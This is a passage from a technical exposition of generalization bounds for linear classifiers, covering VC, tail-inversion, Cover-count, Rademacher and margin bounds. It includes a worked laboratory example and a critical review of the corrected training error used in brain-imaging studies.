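Catoni's formula holds only if the training error is below 0.5 and the limit it gives is at most 0.5. The laboratory's data fail the second condition, because with k = 16, D is 0.282 and the formula gives 0.57. Catoni derives the formula from the inequality R − r ≤ √(2D · v), which still applies. Here v is R(1 − R) for R up to 0.5 and 1/4 above that. Setting v to 1/4 gives a valid limit of 0.20 + √(D/2) = 0.58, compared with Vapnik's 0.66.

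Catoni's proof requires the cases to be independent but not to come from one population. If they come from several, R is the average error rate over the populations that supplied them. The proof also applies when a laboratory already has the measurements of the patients it wants to classify and lacks only their diagnoses. The limit is then on the error rate for those patients, and in the example it is 0.420, almost the same as for future cases.

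### Inverting the hypergeometric tail

All the formulas so far replace an exact probability with something easier to write down. The exact probability concerns a fixed set of n + m′ cases, of which K are errors, and a random choice of n of them to be the training sample. The number of errors among those n follows the hypergeometric distribution, the same one that describes drawing marbles from an urn without putting them back. The probability of k or fewer training errors is

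Σ C(K, j) · C(n + m′ − K, n − j) / C(n + m′, n), summed over j = 0, 1, …, k.

Leboeuf and colleagues leave this sum as it is and invert it by computer, just as the binomial tail test-set bound inverts the binomial sum. The computer finds the smallest K at which the probability is at most δ/(4m(n + m′)). Any rule with k training errors then has at most K − 1 errors on all n + m′ cases, so the upper limit on its true error is (K − 1 − k)/m′.

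For the running example with 100 ghost cases, the permitted probability is 0.05 divided by 4 × 5.9 million, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. If 81 of the 200 cases are errors, the probability that 20 or fewer land in the training half is 2.3 × 10⁻⁹, slightly above the permitted value. At 82 errors the probability is 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, so K is 82, the ghost sample can contain at most 61 errors, and the limit is 0.61. With 400 ghost cases the number of labellings rises to 93 million, K is 240, and the limit drops to 219/400 = 0.55. Using 1,000 ghost cases changes the limit by less than 0.01.

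The guarantee holds only if the laboratory chooses m′ before it sees its training error. Leboeuf and colleagues suggest setting m′ to about 4n when the expected training error is below 10%. Across 880 combinations of settings, the best choice of m′ lowered the limit by 8% to 10% compared with m′ = n.

Their comparisons use a larger class than straight lines in the plane. At n = 2,000, h = 50, δ = 0.05 and no training errors, tail inversion gives an error limit of 0.165, Catoni's bound 0.300, Vapnik's ordinary form 0.370 and the relative form 0.547. With a training error of 0.10, the tail inversion limit falls below 0.5 at about 565 cases and Catoni's at about 1,260. They also built a relative-deviation version of tail inversion, which was slightly looser. This makes sense because the exact distribution already varies less when errors are rare, so a separate correction adds nothing.

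They also tested chaining bounds. Chaining approximates the class by successively finer groups of similar rules, which removes a factor of ln n that theory shows is unnecessary. Its penalty shrinks at the best possible rate as n grows for rules that make some training errors, but tail inversion's penalty shrinks faster for rules that make none. The constant in chaining is also so large that the chaining bound they examined becomes tighter than Vapnik's ordinary form only at around 10³³⁵ cases per unit of VC dimension. For the laboratory's 100 cases, it gives an upper limit of about 10 on a probability.

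### The normal approximation of January 2026

Leboeuf and colleagues used the exact distribution of the error count. Iosevich and colleagues went the other way and replaced it with a normal distribution, plus an allowance for the approximation error. Their bound on the probability of a gap larger than ε is

m(n) · (e^(−2nε²) / (ε√(2πn)) + 0.4748/√n).

The first term is smaller than the Hoeffding term 2e^(−2nε²) once ε√n exceeds about 0.2. The paper describes the result as an improvement for moderate deviations and states that the second term becomes negligible as ε√n grows.

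The second term does not depend on ε, while the exponential first term falls very quickly. At n = 100 and ε = 0.3, the first term is 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the second is 0.047. The growth function multiplies both terms. For straight lines and 100 cases, Sauer's sum is 166,751, so the bound on the probability is above 7,900 whatever ε is, and it gets worse with more data. Even for thresholds on one measurement, which have only n + 1 labellings, the second term times the growth function exceeds 1 for every n from 2 upwards.

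The remaining case is a single rule fixed in advance, where at n = 100 the new expression is smaller than Hoeffding's for ε between about 0.02 and 0.13. The failure probability in that range is still above 5%, and a laboratory with such a rule would use the exact binomial limit anyway. The constant is also too small for most error rates, because the standard theorem multiplies 0.4748 by (p² + (1 − p)²)/√(p(1 − p)), which is 1.7 at p = 0.2. The union bound over labellings of the training sample also has the flaw described earlier. The refinement therefore does not help with train-set bounds at any sample size.

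### Where the remaining looseness comes from

The running example shows roughly how much each step of the proof raises the limit once the tail is exact. For a line fixed in advance, the binomial limit is 0.277. A ghost sample of 400 cases, with its factor of 4, adds 0.04 and brings the limit to 0.32. Allowing for 93 million labellings adds another 0.23 and brings it to 0.55.

*Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate* (Bottou, 2014) traces the counting loss to three sources. The growth function is a worst case, the union bound double counts when similar rules fail together, and the bound covers rules that no sensible training method would pick.

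He measured how much this matters with a small neural network with 60,000 adjustable parameters. He trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits, tested it on another 500, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the same 1,000 images. The median training error was 0.075 and the median test error was 0.14. The VC bound on the median test error was 1.25, because such a network can label the 1,000 images in all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) possible ways.

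Bottou then counted only the patterns of mistakes that training produced. A count of 62 would have made the bound match the observed median, but 18,000 splits gave 18,000 different patterns, which implies more than 10⁸ in all with 80% confidence. Even 10⁸ patterns would put the bound within a factor of two of the observed gap. Overlap between failures explains much of the remaining discrepancy. The mistakes of two trained networks differed on about 75 images, compared with about 180 if mistakes were scattered at random. When Bottou grouped similar patterns and counted the groups, the bound on the median test error came within a factor of two of the actual value.

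This took thousands of training runs and the labels of the test images, so it can help diagnose the bound, but the laboratory could not use it in place of a bound.

In *Recent Advances on Generalization Bounds*, Vorontsov (2011) reached a similar diagnosis by splitting the VC argument into an exact formula for one classifier and two lossy steps, the uniform bound and the union bound. He then tested repairs on an artificial task with two features, 100 cases and perfectly separable classes. Using the fact that neighbouring lines differ on a single case improved on the union bound, but for small ε the value still ran into the hundreds, although the probability being bounded cannot exceed 1. Adding the fact that training rarely picks lines with many errors brought the value below 3. These repairs also require the labels of the hidden half.

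Ishkina and Vorontsov (2021), in *Исследование завышенности оценок переобучения пороговых решающих правил*, a study of thresholds on one measurement, cite experiments in which VC bounds overstated the probability of overfitting by 6 to 12 orders of magnitude. They attribute this mainly to the fact that the bounds do not depend on the particular sample. In their own simulations, they compared families of rules whose best member always had the same error rate, 24.5% on 200 cases. A family overfitted more when many of its rules came close to that best rate and when those rules differed more from one another, but a worst-case bound gives all these families the same penalty.

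A large reduction in the probability bound gives a much smaller reduction in the penalty, because the bound enters the penalty through a logarithm and a square root. If the bound in the running example were too high by a factor of 10⁶, removing that factor would subtract 13.8 from the 19.98 under the root and lower Vapnik's penalty from 0.447 to 0.25.

### The running example under every form

The last table gives the limits for 100 cases, h = 3 and δ = 0.05, with 20 training errors and with none. Bounds that need the growth function use the estimate (er/h)ʰ for r points; Sauer's sum would lower the limits for 20 errors by 0.01 to 0.06. With 20 errors, every train-set limit is at least 0.5, which is no better than guessing between two equally common classes. At the same training error rate, tail inversion would need about 140 cases to give a limit below 0.5.

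| Form | 20 errors | No errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Original, 1971 | 1.46 | 1.26 |
| Vapnik, relative deviation | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| Vapnik, ordinary (with the 1/n term) | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Tail inversion, 100 ghost cases | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Catoni, 1,600 ghost cases | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Tail inversion, 400 ghost cases | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Normal approximation, 2026 | no limit | no limit |
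| Exact binomial, valid only for a line fixed in advance | 0.28 | 0.03 |

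## Counting the possible linear rules: the corrected training error used in brain imaging

All the VC bounds so far describe the class of rules by its VC dimension and use Sauer's lemma to limit the number of labellings. For straight lines, geometry gives the exact number, which is much smaller. With 100 cases and two features, Sauer's sum allows 166,751 labellings, but straight lines can produce at most 9,902. Górriz, Ramirez and Suckling (2019), in *On the computation of distribution-free performance bounds*, used a count of this kind in a train-set bound for brain imaging, where samples of a hundred scans are normal. Their penalty is at most about half of Vapnik's, and their group has since applied it to Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and schizophrenia. However, the published derivation does not prove the bound, and some of the later studies contain results in which the bound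 fails.

### Cover's count

The count comes from a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. It concerns flat boundaries that pass through the origin, the point where every feature is zero. Suppose n cases with d features lie in general position, meaning that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent. The number of labellings that such boundaries can produce is then

N(n, d) = 2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)].

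With two features, a line through the origin can label n cases in 2n ways. Rotating the line through a full circle makes it cross each case twice, and each crossing changes one label.

The general proof adds one case at a time. Take a labelling of the first n cases that some boundary produces. If every boundary with that labelling leaves the new case on the same side, the labelling extends in only one way. If some boundaries leave it on one side and some on the other, the labelling extends in two ways, and a boundary in between passes exactly through the new case. Boundaries that pass through both the origin and the new case have one dimension fewer to move in, so they produce N(n, d−1) labellings of the first n cases. That is how many labellings extend in two ways, and therefore

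N(n+1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d−1).

The recursion here is an equality, whereas the recursion of the same form behind Sauer's lemma gives only an upper limit. Cases that are not in general position produce fewer labellings, so the formula is still an upper limit for them.

Most classifiers have an offset, which lets the boundary miss the origin. Cover's theorem also applies to these classifiers, with one extra dimension, because the offset acts as the weight on an added feature that always equals 1. Boundaries with an offset therefore produce N(n, d+1) labellings. For straight lines in two features this is n² − n + 2, which gives the 9,902 for 100 cases.

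### The 2019 penalty

Górriz and colleagues treat the N(n, d) labellings as a finite list of rules. They apply Hoeffding's inequality to each rule, add up the failure probabilities with the union bound, and obtain the penalty

√(ln(N(n, d)/δ) / 2n).

Their example has 120 cases and δ = 0.05. The table compares the formula's values with the ones they published and with Vapnik's penalty, for which they use h = d + 1.

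| Features d | 2019 formula | Printed value | Vapnik's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.124 | 0.1398 | 0.365 |
| 2 | 0.188 | 0.1879 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 0.229 | 0.2286 | 0.454 |

The printed value for one feature does not follow from the formula and is probably a mistake. The other two values agree with the formula to within 0.0002.

The penalty of Górriz and colleagues differs from Vapnik's mainly because his proof uses a ghost sample and theirs does not. They attribute the difference to his formula limiting deviations in both directions, whereas theirs limits only one. But a second direction would add at most ln 2 under the square root, which changes Vapnik's penalty by less than 0.01.

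For the running example, the 2019 formula gives N(100, 2) = 200 and a penalty of 0.20. The upper limit on the error rate would be 0.40, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best valid limit in the previous section was 0.55.

### The missing offset and the missing ghost sample

N(n, d) counts boundaries through the origin, while h = d + 1 is the VC dimension of boundaries with an offset, so the comparison with Vapnik's penalty mixes two classes of rules. For boundaries through the origin, h = d, and Vapnik's penalty for the running example would be 0.395 instead of 0.447. The laboratory's line has an offset, so the right count is N(100, 3) = 9,902, which raises the 2019 penalty from 0.20 to 0.25 and the limit from 0.40 to 0.45.

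With a single feature, the bound fails too often if the count of labellings leaves out the offset. N(n, 1) is 2 for any n, because with a boundary at zero the positive values are either all labelled "patient" or all labelled "healthy". A rule with an offset can put its threshold anywhere and so has 2n labellings. Suppose the feature is pure noise, so that every threshold has a true error of 0.5. With 100 cases, the formula's penalty for one feature is 0.136, so the limit is too low whenever the best threshold makes 36 errors or fewer. An exact calculation, treating the labels as a random walk, shows that this happens in 8.7% of samples, above the bound's stated maximum of 5%.

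A deeper problem is that the 2019 derivation omits the ghost sample. It treats labellings of the training cases as rules fixed in advance, and the 2026 refinement by Iosevich and colleagues contains the same mistake.

This step can fail for linear rules with many features. Take one measurement t and use its first 200 powers, t, t², …, t²⁰⁰, as the features. For any 100 training cases, some linear rule in these features outputs "patient" only when t is very close to its value in one of those cases. If the whole population consists of patients, that rule has a training error of 0 and a true error close to 1. With N = 2¹⁰⁰, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.60 on its true error.

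### Why the numbers may still be roughly right

With two features and 100 cases, nothing that extreme can happen, and the union bound is conservative. In the pure-noise example with one feature, the corrected count of 200 labellings raises the penalty to 0.204. The limit then fails in 0.08% of samples, far below the permitted 5%.

The 2019 argument is a proof when the labels are pure noise, provided the count includes the offset. If the labels are coin tosses independent of the features, every rule has a true error of exactly 0.5. The features alone determine which labellings the linear rules can produce, so the list of labellings is fixed before the labels are drawn and the union bound applies. The corrected training error is therefore a legitimate test of whether the features carry any information about the class.

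The running example passes that test easily. If the labels were coin tosses, the probability that a particular labelling has 20 or fewer errors in 100 would be 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying by the 9,902 labellings gives 0.000006, so the laboratory can be confident that its two features are related to the diagnosis. But the argument does not establish that the line's error on new patients is below 0.45.

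Cover's count can also improve the proven bounds. The tables in the previous section used the estimate (er/h)ʰ for the growth function, but its exact value for straight lines and r points is r² − r + 2. For 200 points that is 39,802, compared with 1,333,501 from Sauer's bound. The next table shows the effect on the running example.

| Formula | Labellings counted | Upper limit | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
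| 2019 formula, no offset | 200 | 0.40 | no |
| 2019 formula with offset | 9,902 | 0.45 | no |
| Vapnik's ordinary form (with the 1/n term), exact count | 39,802 | 0.60 | yes |
| Tail inversion with 400 ghost cases, exact count | 249,502 | 0.49 | yes |

The bound from tail inversion drops from 0.55 to 0.49, so a valid train-set bound can barely certify that the laboratory's linear rule does better than chance. The 2019 formula with the offset included gives a value 0.04 lower, so for two features and 100 cases the shortcut's error is smaller than one might fear.

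### The 2019 experiments

Górriz and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data designed to imitate a diagnosis with hidden subgroups. They drew 20,000 points from a normal distribution in one to eight dimensions and grouped them into four clusters. Each cluster in turn represented the healthy controls, with the other three together representing the patients, which gave four classification problems. From each problem they sampled 100 to 500 cases and trained a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the results.

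The average upper limit lay above the average error estimates and below Vapnik's limit. That is encouraging, but it does not measure coverage, because an average over runs does not show how often the limit failed. A bound with δ = 0.05 should fail in at most two or three runs out of 50. The "actual risk" was also the error of a classifier fitted to the whole artificial population. A classifier trained on 100 cases usually does worse than that, so the limit was easier to satisfy than it would have been in practice.

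As expected, the training error was more optimistic than cross-validation, but only slightly in these low dimensions. It also varied less between samples. In the task where the data most clearly formed several separate peaks, cross-validation overestimated the true error. Górriz and colleagues attribute this to uneven folds. When 100 cases from two equal subgroups are split into ten folds, a given fold contains four or fewer members of the first subgroup 37% of the time.

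The second experiment used data from a public competition on Alzheimer's disease. Its training set had 240 people, 60 in each of four groups: healthy, mildly impaired and stable, mildly impaired and later diagnosed with Alzheimer's, and already diagnosed. Górriz and colleagues extracted a small number of features from 429 measurements per person and trained linear classifiers on them. The training accuracy was 57.8% and the ten-fold cross-validated accuracy was 51.1%. On the competition's 160 real test participants, whose labels the organisers had withheld, the method reached 58.1%, or 93 correct. Computing the training accuracy took 40 seconds, compared with 425 for cross-validation.

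The test result is only weak evidence that training accuracy is a better predictor than cross-validation, although it was closer in this case. The 58.1% comes from one of ten submissions, and the paper singles it out for its accuracy on the test set. Accuracy measured on 160 people also has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the 7-point gap to the cross-validated figure is less than two standard deviations, even before allowing for the choice among ten. The comparison doesn't test the penalty either, because both estimates are uncorrected. With more than ten extracted features, the training accuracy became too optimistic.

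### Resubstitution with upper bound correction

Jiménez-Mesa, Ramírez and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning in current neuroimaging*, named the procedure "resubstitution with upper bound correction". It trains on every case, counts the training errors and adds the 2019 penalty. They combined it with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a scan into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the original. The autoencoder reduced each person's data to 20 features. Partial least squares then reduced these to one number by finding the combination that varies most closely with the labels, and a linear support vector machine classified people by that number.

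With one feature, the penalty is small, at 0.0665 for 417 people, 188 of them with Alzheimer's disease. Vapnik's formula gives 0.210, or 0.168 with the exact count for thresholds, so a proved penalty would be two and a half times the one used. The choice of penalty matters little here because the signal is strong. The training accuracy and the ten-fold accuracy were both 83.2%, and the corrected accuracy was 76.6%.

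To check for false positives, Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues split healthy people at random into two groups and ran the method as if the groups had different diagnoses. They did this 1,000 times in each of three data sets. The false-positive rates were 4.4%, 3.3% and 4.4%, close to the intended 5%. Using Vapnik's penalty instead of their own gave exactly the same rates.

That agreement is expected because the study decides significance with a permutation test, which ranks an error among the errors from scrambled labels. Adding the same penalty to every error doesn't change the ranks, so a penalty of any size, including zero, gives the same result. The false-positive rate is close to 5% because of how it was calculated. Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues ranked each of the 1,000 scrambled results against the same 1,000 results and counted how many fell in the lowest 5%. That share cannot exceed 5% whatever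 the method does, and ties push it slightly lower, so these rates are not evidence for the bound.

The same experiments directly test whether the corrected accuracy is a lower limit on the true accuracy, as intended. When healthy people are split at random, every rule has a true accuracy of 0.5, so the corrected accuracy should exceed 0.5 in at most 5% of the runs. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs. For the fourth column, the researchers used partial least squares to extract a single feature anew for each set of scrambled labels. For the last column, they extracted one feature beforehand with principal component analysis, which does not use labels.

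| Data set | Healthy people | Penalty | Corrected accuracy, feature fitted to the labels | Corrected accuracy, feature fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 229 | 0.090 | 0.503 | 0.399 |
| MCI prediction | 100 | 0.136 | 0.483 | 0.397 |
| DIAN | 123 | 0.122 | 0.461 | 0.407 |

The last column shows the published training accuracy minus each data set's own penalty, because two of the corrected figures in the paper were calculated with the penalty of a different data set.

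With the feature fixed beforehand, the limit behaves as it should. The spread of the results implies that it exceeded 0.5 in fewer than 1% of runs. With the feature fitted to the labels, it exceeded 0.5 in roughly 53% of the ADNI runs, 32% of the MCI runs and 10% of the DIAN runs, assuming normally distributed results. In the first data set, then, a limit that should hold 95% of the time held less than half the time. (The ADNI classifier also combined the verdicts of ten brain regions, which no count for a single linear rule covers.)

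The formula counted rules with one feature, but partial least squares had searched 20 features for that one. Counting linear rules with 20 features and an offset would raise the penalty for 100 people from 0.136 to 0.51. Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues note that the corrected accuracy on scrambled labels is close to the cross-validated accuracy, and regard this as a sign that the correction works. An estimate of the error should average 0.5 on scrambled labels, but an upper limit should average more, because a limit that averaged 0.5 would be too low about half the time.

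They also report that the corrected training error has more statistical power than cross-validation. In the DIAN data, which compare carriers of an inherited Alzheimer's mutation with non-carriers, the permutation test gave p = 0.002 for the corrected training error and 0.08 for ten-fold cross-validation. Part of this difference arises because their cross-validation test ranked an average accuracy among the results of single folds of about 25 people each, which vary far more than an average does.

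### Statistical Agnostic Mapping

Gorriz, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Agnostic Mapping*, used the corrected training error to find out which parts of the brain differ between two groups. The usual software for this, Statistical Parametric Mapping (SPM), runs a t-test at every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. Statistical Agnostic Mapping works region by region instead:

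1. An atlas divides the brain into 116 regions.
2. In each region, partial least squares reduces the voxels to one feature.
3. A linear support vector machine separates the groups, and the method subtracts the penalty from its training accuracy.
4. A test for a proportion compares the corrected accuracy with 0.5 and marks the region if the difference is significant.

The test in the last step divides by a standard error of √(0.25/116), where 116 is the number of regions. It should use the number of people instead, because an accuracy is a share of people. With 116, the margin at the 5% level is 0.076 whether the study has 50 participants or 500. A region in a study with 100 people would need a training accuracy of about 71%, the sum of 0.5, the margin and a penalty of 0.136.

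In the Alzheimer's data, Statistical Agnostic Mapping marked the same regions with 200 people as with 417. SPM's map spread as the sample grew, until it touched more than 80 of the 116 regions. SPM's main findings lay inside the regions that Statistical Agnostic Mapping marked. When the researchers divided the atlas into as many as 464 pieces, the Statistical Agnostic Mapping results stayed similar, though finer pieces risked more false positives.

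The false-positive tests used random groups of 50, 100 and 228 healthy people, with a total of 48,000 analyses. Here the choice of penalty does affect the outcome, because the test compares the corrected accuracy with a fixed 0.5. With Vapnik's penalty, the false-positive rate was often below the intended level. With the 2019 penalty, it was close to the intended level and hardly changed with group size. SPM produced far too many false positives when it tested clusters of voxels without correcting for multiple tests, and too few when it tested single voxels with correction.

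This is the best evidence in favour of the 2019 penalty, but it supports only the procedure as a whole, and only on one collection of scans. Partial least squares makes the training accuracy too high, while the extra margin of 0.076 makes the test stricter. The two errors probably offset each other in these data. They might not with more voxels per region or a feature extractor that fits the labels more closely, and no theorem covers the combination.

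Gorriz and colleagues also found that the share of regions marked in patients stayed nearly constant as the sample grew, and they present this as a strength. A test normally finds more true differences with more data, so a constant rate could equally mean that the method misses small effects. They applied the method to a listening experiment as well, but its 84 brain volumes all came from one person and so were not independent.

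### The schizophrenia study

In *Machine learning in small sample neuroimaging studies*, Jimenez-Mesa, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) compared the brain folds of 58 people with schizophrenia and 56 healthy controls. The 147 measurements per person were the length, mean depth and maximum depth of the folds in 49 areas. They balanced the groups, so each run used 112 people. The penalty was 0.2675 with four features and 0.3695 with nine. Both values match the 2019 formula. Counting the offset in their support vector machine would raise the four-feature penalty to 0.294.

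They repeated each analysis 1,000 times with the people in a different order, and averaged the results.

| Input to the classifier | Ten-fold accuracy | Corrected training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine measurements chosen by classical tests | 66.3% | 34.4% |
| Four components extracted from nine selected measurements | 63.1% | 43.8% |
| Four components extracted from all 147 measurements | 49.6% | 68.9% |

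In the first two rows the corrected accuracy is below 50%, so the bound cannot show that the classifier beats chance. The ten-fold cross-validated accuracies in those rows are also too high, because the same labels guided the choice of the nine measurements. Only the last row has a corrected accuracy above 50%, but its cross-validated accuracy is at chance level.

The two figures in the last row cannot both be right, because classifiers trained on nine tenths of the data would hardly average 49.6% on the rest if the true accuracy were at least 68.9%. The uncorrected training accuracy was 95.6%, and accuracy on the training folds of the cross-validation was similar, at 97.2%. This is overfitting, and a penalty of 0.2675 does not correct it. Partial least squares had used the labels to build its four components from 147 measurements. Linear rules with 147 features can label 112 people in every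 possible way, and for that many labellings the 2019 formula gives a penalty of 0.60. The lower limit on the accuracy would then be 36%, which is too low to be informative.

Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They treat the 68.9% as evidence in favour of the corrected training error and recommend it for small samples with few features. Their advice to keep the number of features small is sound, but the number that matters is how many features were available before any selection that used the labels.

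The approach is still in use. *Latent space projections and atlases* (2025) fits linear classifiers to a full set of brain scans and takes a worst-case error below chance as evidence that the groups differ. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues, 2024) proposed a successor that adds an upper bound to the cross-validated error instead of the training error. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) includes a bound for linear classifiers whose proof does use a ghost sample. In the paper's main two-feature simulation, that bound equals 1 for every sample size up to 200.

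## Measuring how well the classifier can fit random labels

Cover's count is exact, but the union bound still adds the failure probabilities of similar lines as if their failures never overlapped. Another kind of penalty avoids counting lines. The laboratory replaces the real diagnoses with coin tosses, trains on those, and measures how few errors its best line makes. Coin tosses contain no pattern to learn, so any success comes from the class's ability to fit noise. The better lines can fit noise on these 100 cases, the weaker a low training error on the real diagnoses is as evidence that a line will work on new cases.

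### From random labels to a bound

The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the features of the 100 cases and put the diagnoses aside.
2. Toss a fair coin for each case to give it a random label.
3. Find the line with the fewest errors on the random labels and record its error.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses and take the average, e, of the recorded errors.

The penalty is 1 − 2e. It is 0 if the best rule does no better than guessing on random labels, and 1 if some rule always fits them perfectly. In symbols, write both the labels and a rule's answers f(x) as +1 or −1, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be the coin tosses. Then

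C = average over the tosses of max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ).

This quantity is the Rademacher complexity of the class on the sample. (Some papers define it as twice this value and halve it in the bound.) Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the class satisfies

R ≤ training error + C̄ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

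where C̄ is the average of C over all the samples that the population could produce.

The proof starts from the largest gap between true error and training error over all classifiers in the class. Replacing one case changes this gap by at most 1/n, so the gap is rarely far from its average, and the square-root term in the bound allows for the difference. The proof then replaces the true error with the error on a ghost sample, a second independent sample of the same size, and uses coin tosses to decide which real and ghost cases swap places. Vapnik's proof goes on to count labellings, but the newer proof doesn't need to, because the average effect of the swaps is no larger than the class's average fit to random labels.

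The laboratory has only one sample, so it can measure C but not C̄. The measured value could be too low by chance, which requires a second allowance. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, give a proof that leads to

R ≤ training error + C + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

At n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.122 in the first formula and 0.407 in the second. Even one draw of random labels gives a usable estimate of C, because changing one label moves the estimate by at most 2/n.

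### The running example

For straight lines in two features, we can work out where C must lie by arithmetic instead of simulation. This assumes that no two cases have identical measurements and that step 3 always finds the best line.

The upper end comes from Cover's count, which gives 9,902 labellings that a line can produce. The number of cases on which any one labelling matches 100 coin tosses is binomial with mean 50. Summing the tail probabilities over all the labellings shows that the best line matches at most 69.6 tosses on average, so C is at most 0.391.

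The lower end comes from perfectly correlated features, which reduce the rules to thresholds. Treating the random labels as a random walk gives an exact formula. The best threshold gets at least 50 + i cases right with probability

4i · [q(i) + q(3i) + q(5i) + …],

where q(i) is the probability of exactly 50 + i heads in 100 tosses. On average the best threshold gets 59.4 cases right, so C is 0.187. Straight lines can always do at least as well as thresholds, so C lies between 0.187 and 0.391 for any 100 distinct cases.

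| How the laboratory obtains the penalty | C | Square-root term | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the highest possible value, without measuring | 0.391 | 0.122 | 0.71 |
| Measures it, and finds the lowest possible value | 0.187 | 0.407 | 0.79 |
| Measures it, and finds the highest possible value | 0.391 | 0.407 | 1.00 |

Measuring the penalty adds 0.285 to the square-root term and can lower C by at most 0.204, so with these constants a laboratory with 100 cases and two features gets a worse limit by measuring. All three limits are vacuous and worse than the 0.49 from tail inversion with the exact count of lines. The random-label penalty accounts better for similarity between rules, but its proof uses cruder allowances for chance, and at this sample size the cruder allowances matter more.

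The balance changes with more data or more features. Bartlett and Mendelson show that, with n training examples, the random-label penalty for a class of VC dimension h shrinks in proportion to √(h/n), without the logarithm in Vapnik's formula. The penalty is also smaller when the features are correlated.

### Flipping half of the labels

Maximal discrepancy, which Bartlett and colleagues propose in the same paper, uses the real diagnoses. The laboratory splits its cases in half and looks for the line whose error on the first half exceeds its error on the second by the most. A large difference shows that a line's error on 50 cases can be a poor guide to its error on 50 others.

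Finding this line takes one ordinary training run. The laboratory flips every label in the first half, leaves the second half alone, and finds the line with the fewest errors on the mixture. If that lowest error is e′, the maximal discrepancy is D = 1 − 2e′. A best line with 33 errors out of 100 would give D = 0.34. Bartlett and Mendelson state the bound as

R ≤ training error + D + 3√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

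and the last term is 0.367 for the laboratory.

Anguita, Ghio and colleagues compared the two penalties in *Maximal Discrepancy Vs. Rademacher Complexity for Error Estimation*, using a problem small enough to solve exactly. The single feature took only the values +1 and −1, which left four possible rules. When the feature determined the class, 30 cases gave an error estimate of 0.152 with maximal discrepancy and 0.210 with random labels. When the feature was useless, so that the true error was 0.5, the estimates were 0.713 and 0.710. The random-label penalty is the same in both problems because it does not depend on the real labels.

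These figures leave out the confidence term, which is 0.74 for 30 cases. Adding it raises both estimates to at least 0.89, even for the problem that four rules solve without error.

### The step that is hard to compute

With 100 cases and two features, a computer can easily find the rule with the fewest errors by checking all 9,902 labellings. With ten features there are up to 3.5 × 10¹³ labellings, and for high-dimensional data an exact search is infeasible. A search that misses the best rule overestimates the minimum number of errors on the random labels. This makes the penalty too small, so the resulting limit may be too low.

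Support vector machines avoid the search by minimising the hinge loss instead of the number of errors. For a case with label y and classifier output f(x), the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). It is easy to minimise but has no maximum, so one case far on the wrong side of the boundary can outweigh all the others. The proofs above therefore don't apply, because they require that replacing one case changes the average by at most 1/n. The label-flipping trick also fails, because it requires the losses for a label and its opposite to add up to 1.

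Anguita, Ghio and Ridella (2010), in *Maximal Discrepancy for Support Vector Machines*, use a "soft" loss, which is half the hinge loss, capped at 1. This fixes both problems, but the soft loss is hard to minimise. They therefore train with the hinge loss, remove the worst case whose loss exceeds the cap, and retrain, repeating until no such case remains. Each removed case counts as a full error in the real data and as no error in the half-flipped data, and both choices raise the limit.

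The procedure can still understate the penalty. Suppose four cases have a single feature, with positives at 2 and 0 and negatives at −2 and 0.9. Hinge training gives f(x) = 0.5x, which has a total soft loss of 1.225 and leaves no case to remove. But f(x) = x + 1 has a total soft loss of 1. If these were the half-flipped data, the procedure would overstate the lowest loss and so understate the discrepancy.

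### Margins

A margin bound exploits the distance between the cases and the boundary. Take a linear rule w·x without an offset, where neither the weights nor any case's features form a vector longer than 1. The rule's margin on a case is y·(w·x), which is positive if the answer is right and grows with the distance from the boundary. The laboratory fixes a target margin γ in advance. A misclassified case costs 1, a correct case with a margin of at least γ costs 0, and cases in between cost 1 − margin/γ. The theorem by Bartlett and Mendelson then gives

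R ≤ average margin cost + 4/(γ√n) + (8/γ + 1)√(ln(4/δ) / 2n).

The length of the vector Σ σᵢxᵢ limits how well a linear rule can fit random labels. The random signs σᵢ make the cases largely cancel, so the sum typically has length at most √n, regardless of the number of features.

Margins therefore help most when there are many features and the classes lie far apart. With 10,000 features and no training errors, Vapnik's penalty falls below 0.5 at about 184,000 cases. If every case has a margin of at least 0.5, the margin bound does so at about 4,400. For 100 cases with that margin the bound is 3.3, so its constants again make it too loose for the laboratory to use. An older margin bound that Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi quote has a leading constant of 27.18 and is at least 28 for 100 cases. PAC-Bayes bounds also use margins, with smaller constants.

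### Counting only the rules with low error

The penalties so far also cover rules that training would never pick. Local Rademacher complexity excludes them by measuring how well only the low-error rules can fit random labels. In an early form of the argument, the complexity of the whole class gives a first bound on the trained rule's error. Rules with error above that bound are dropped, and the smaller class gives a tighter bound. These two steps repeat until the bound stops improving.

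The reduction can be large when the data are easy to classify. Suppose a threshold on one measurement separates the laboratory's 100 cases perfectly. Thresholds can label these cases in 200 ways, but only 11 of those labellings make five errors or fewer, and these agree on 90 of the cases. Their average fit to random labels is 0.042, compared with 0.187 for all thresholds. A VC penalty would be the same in both cases.

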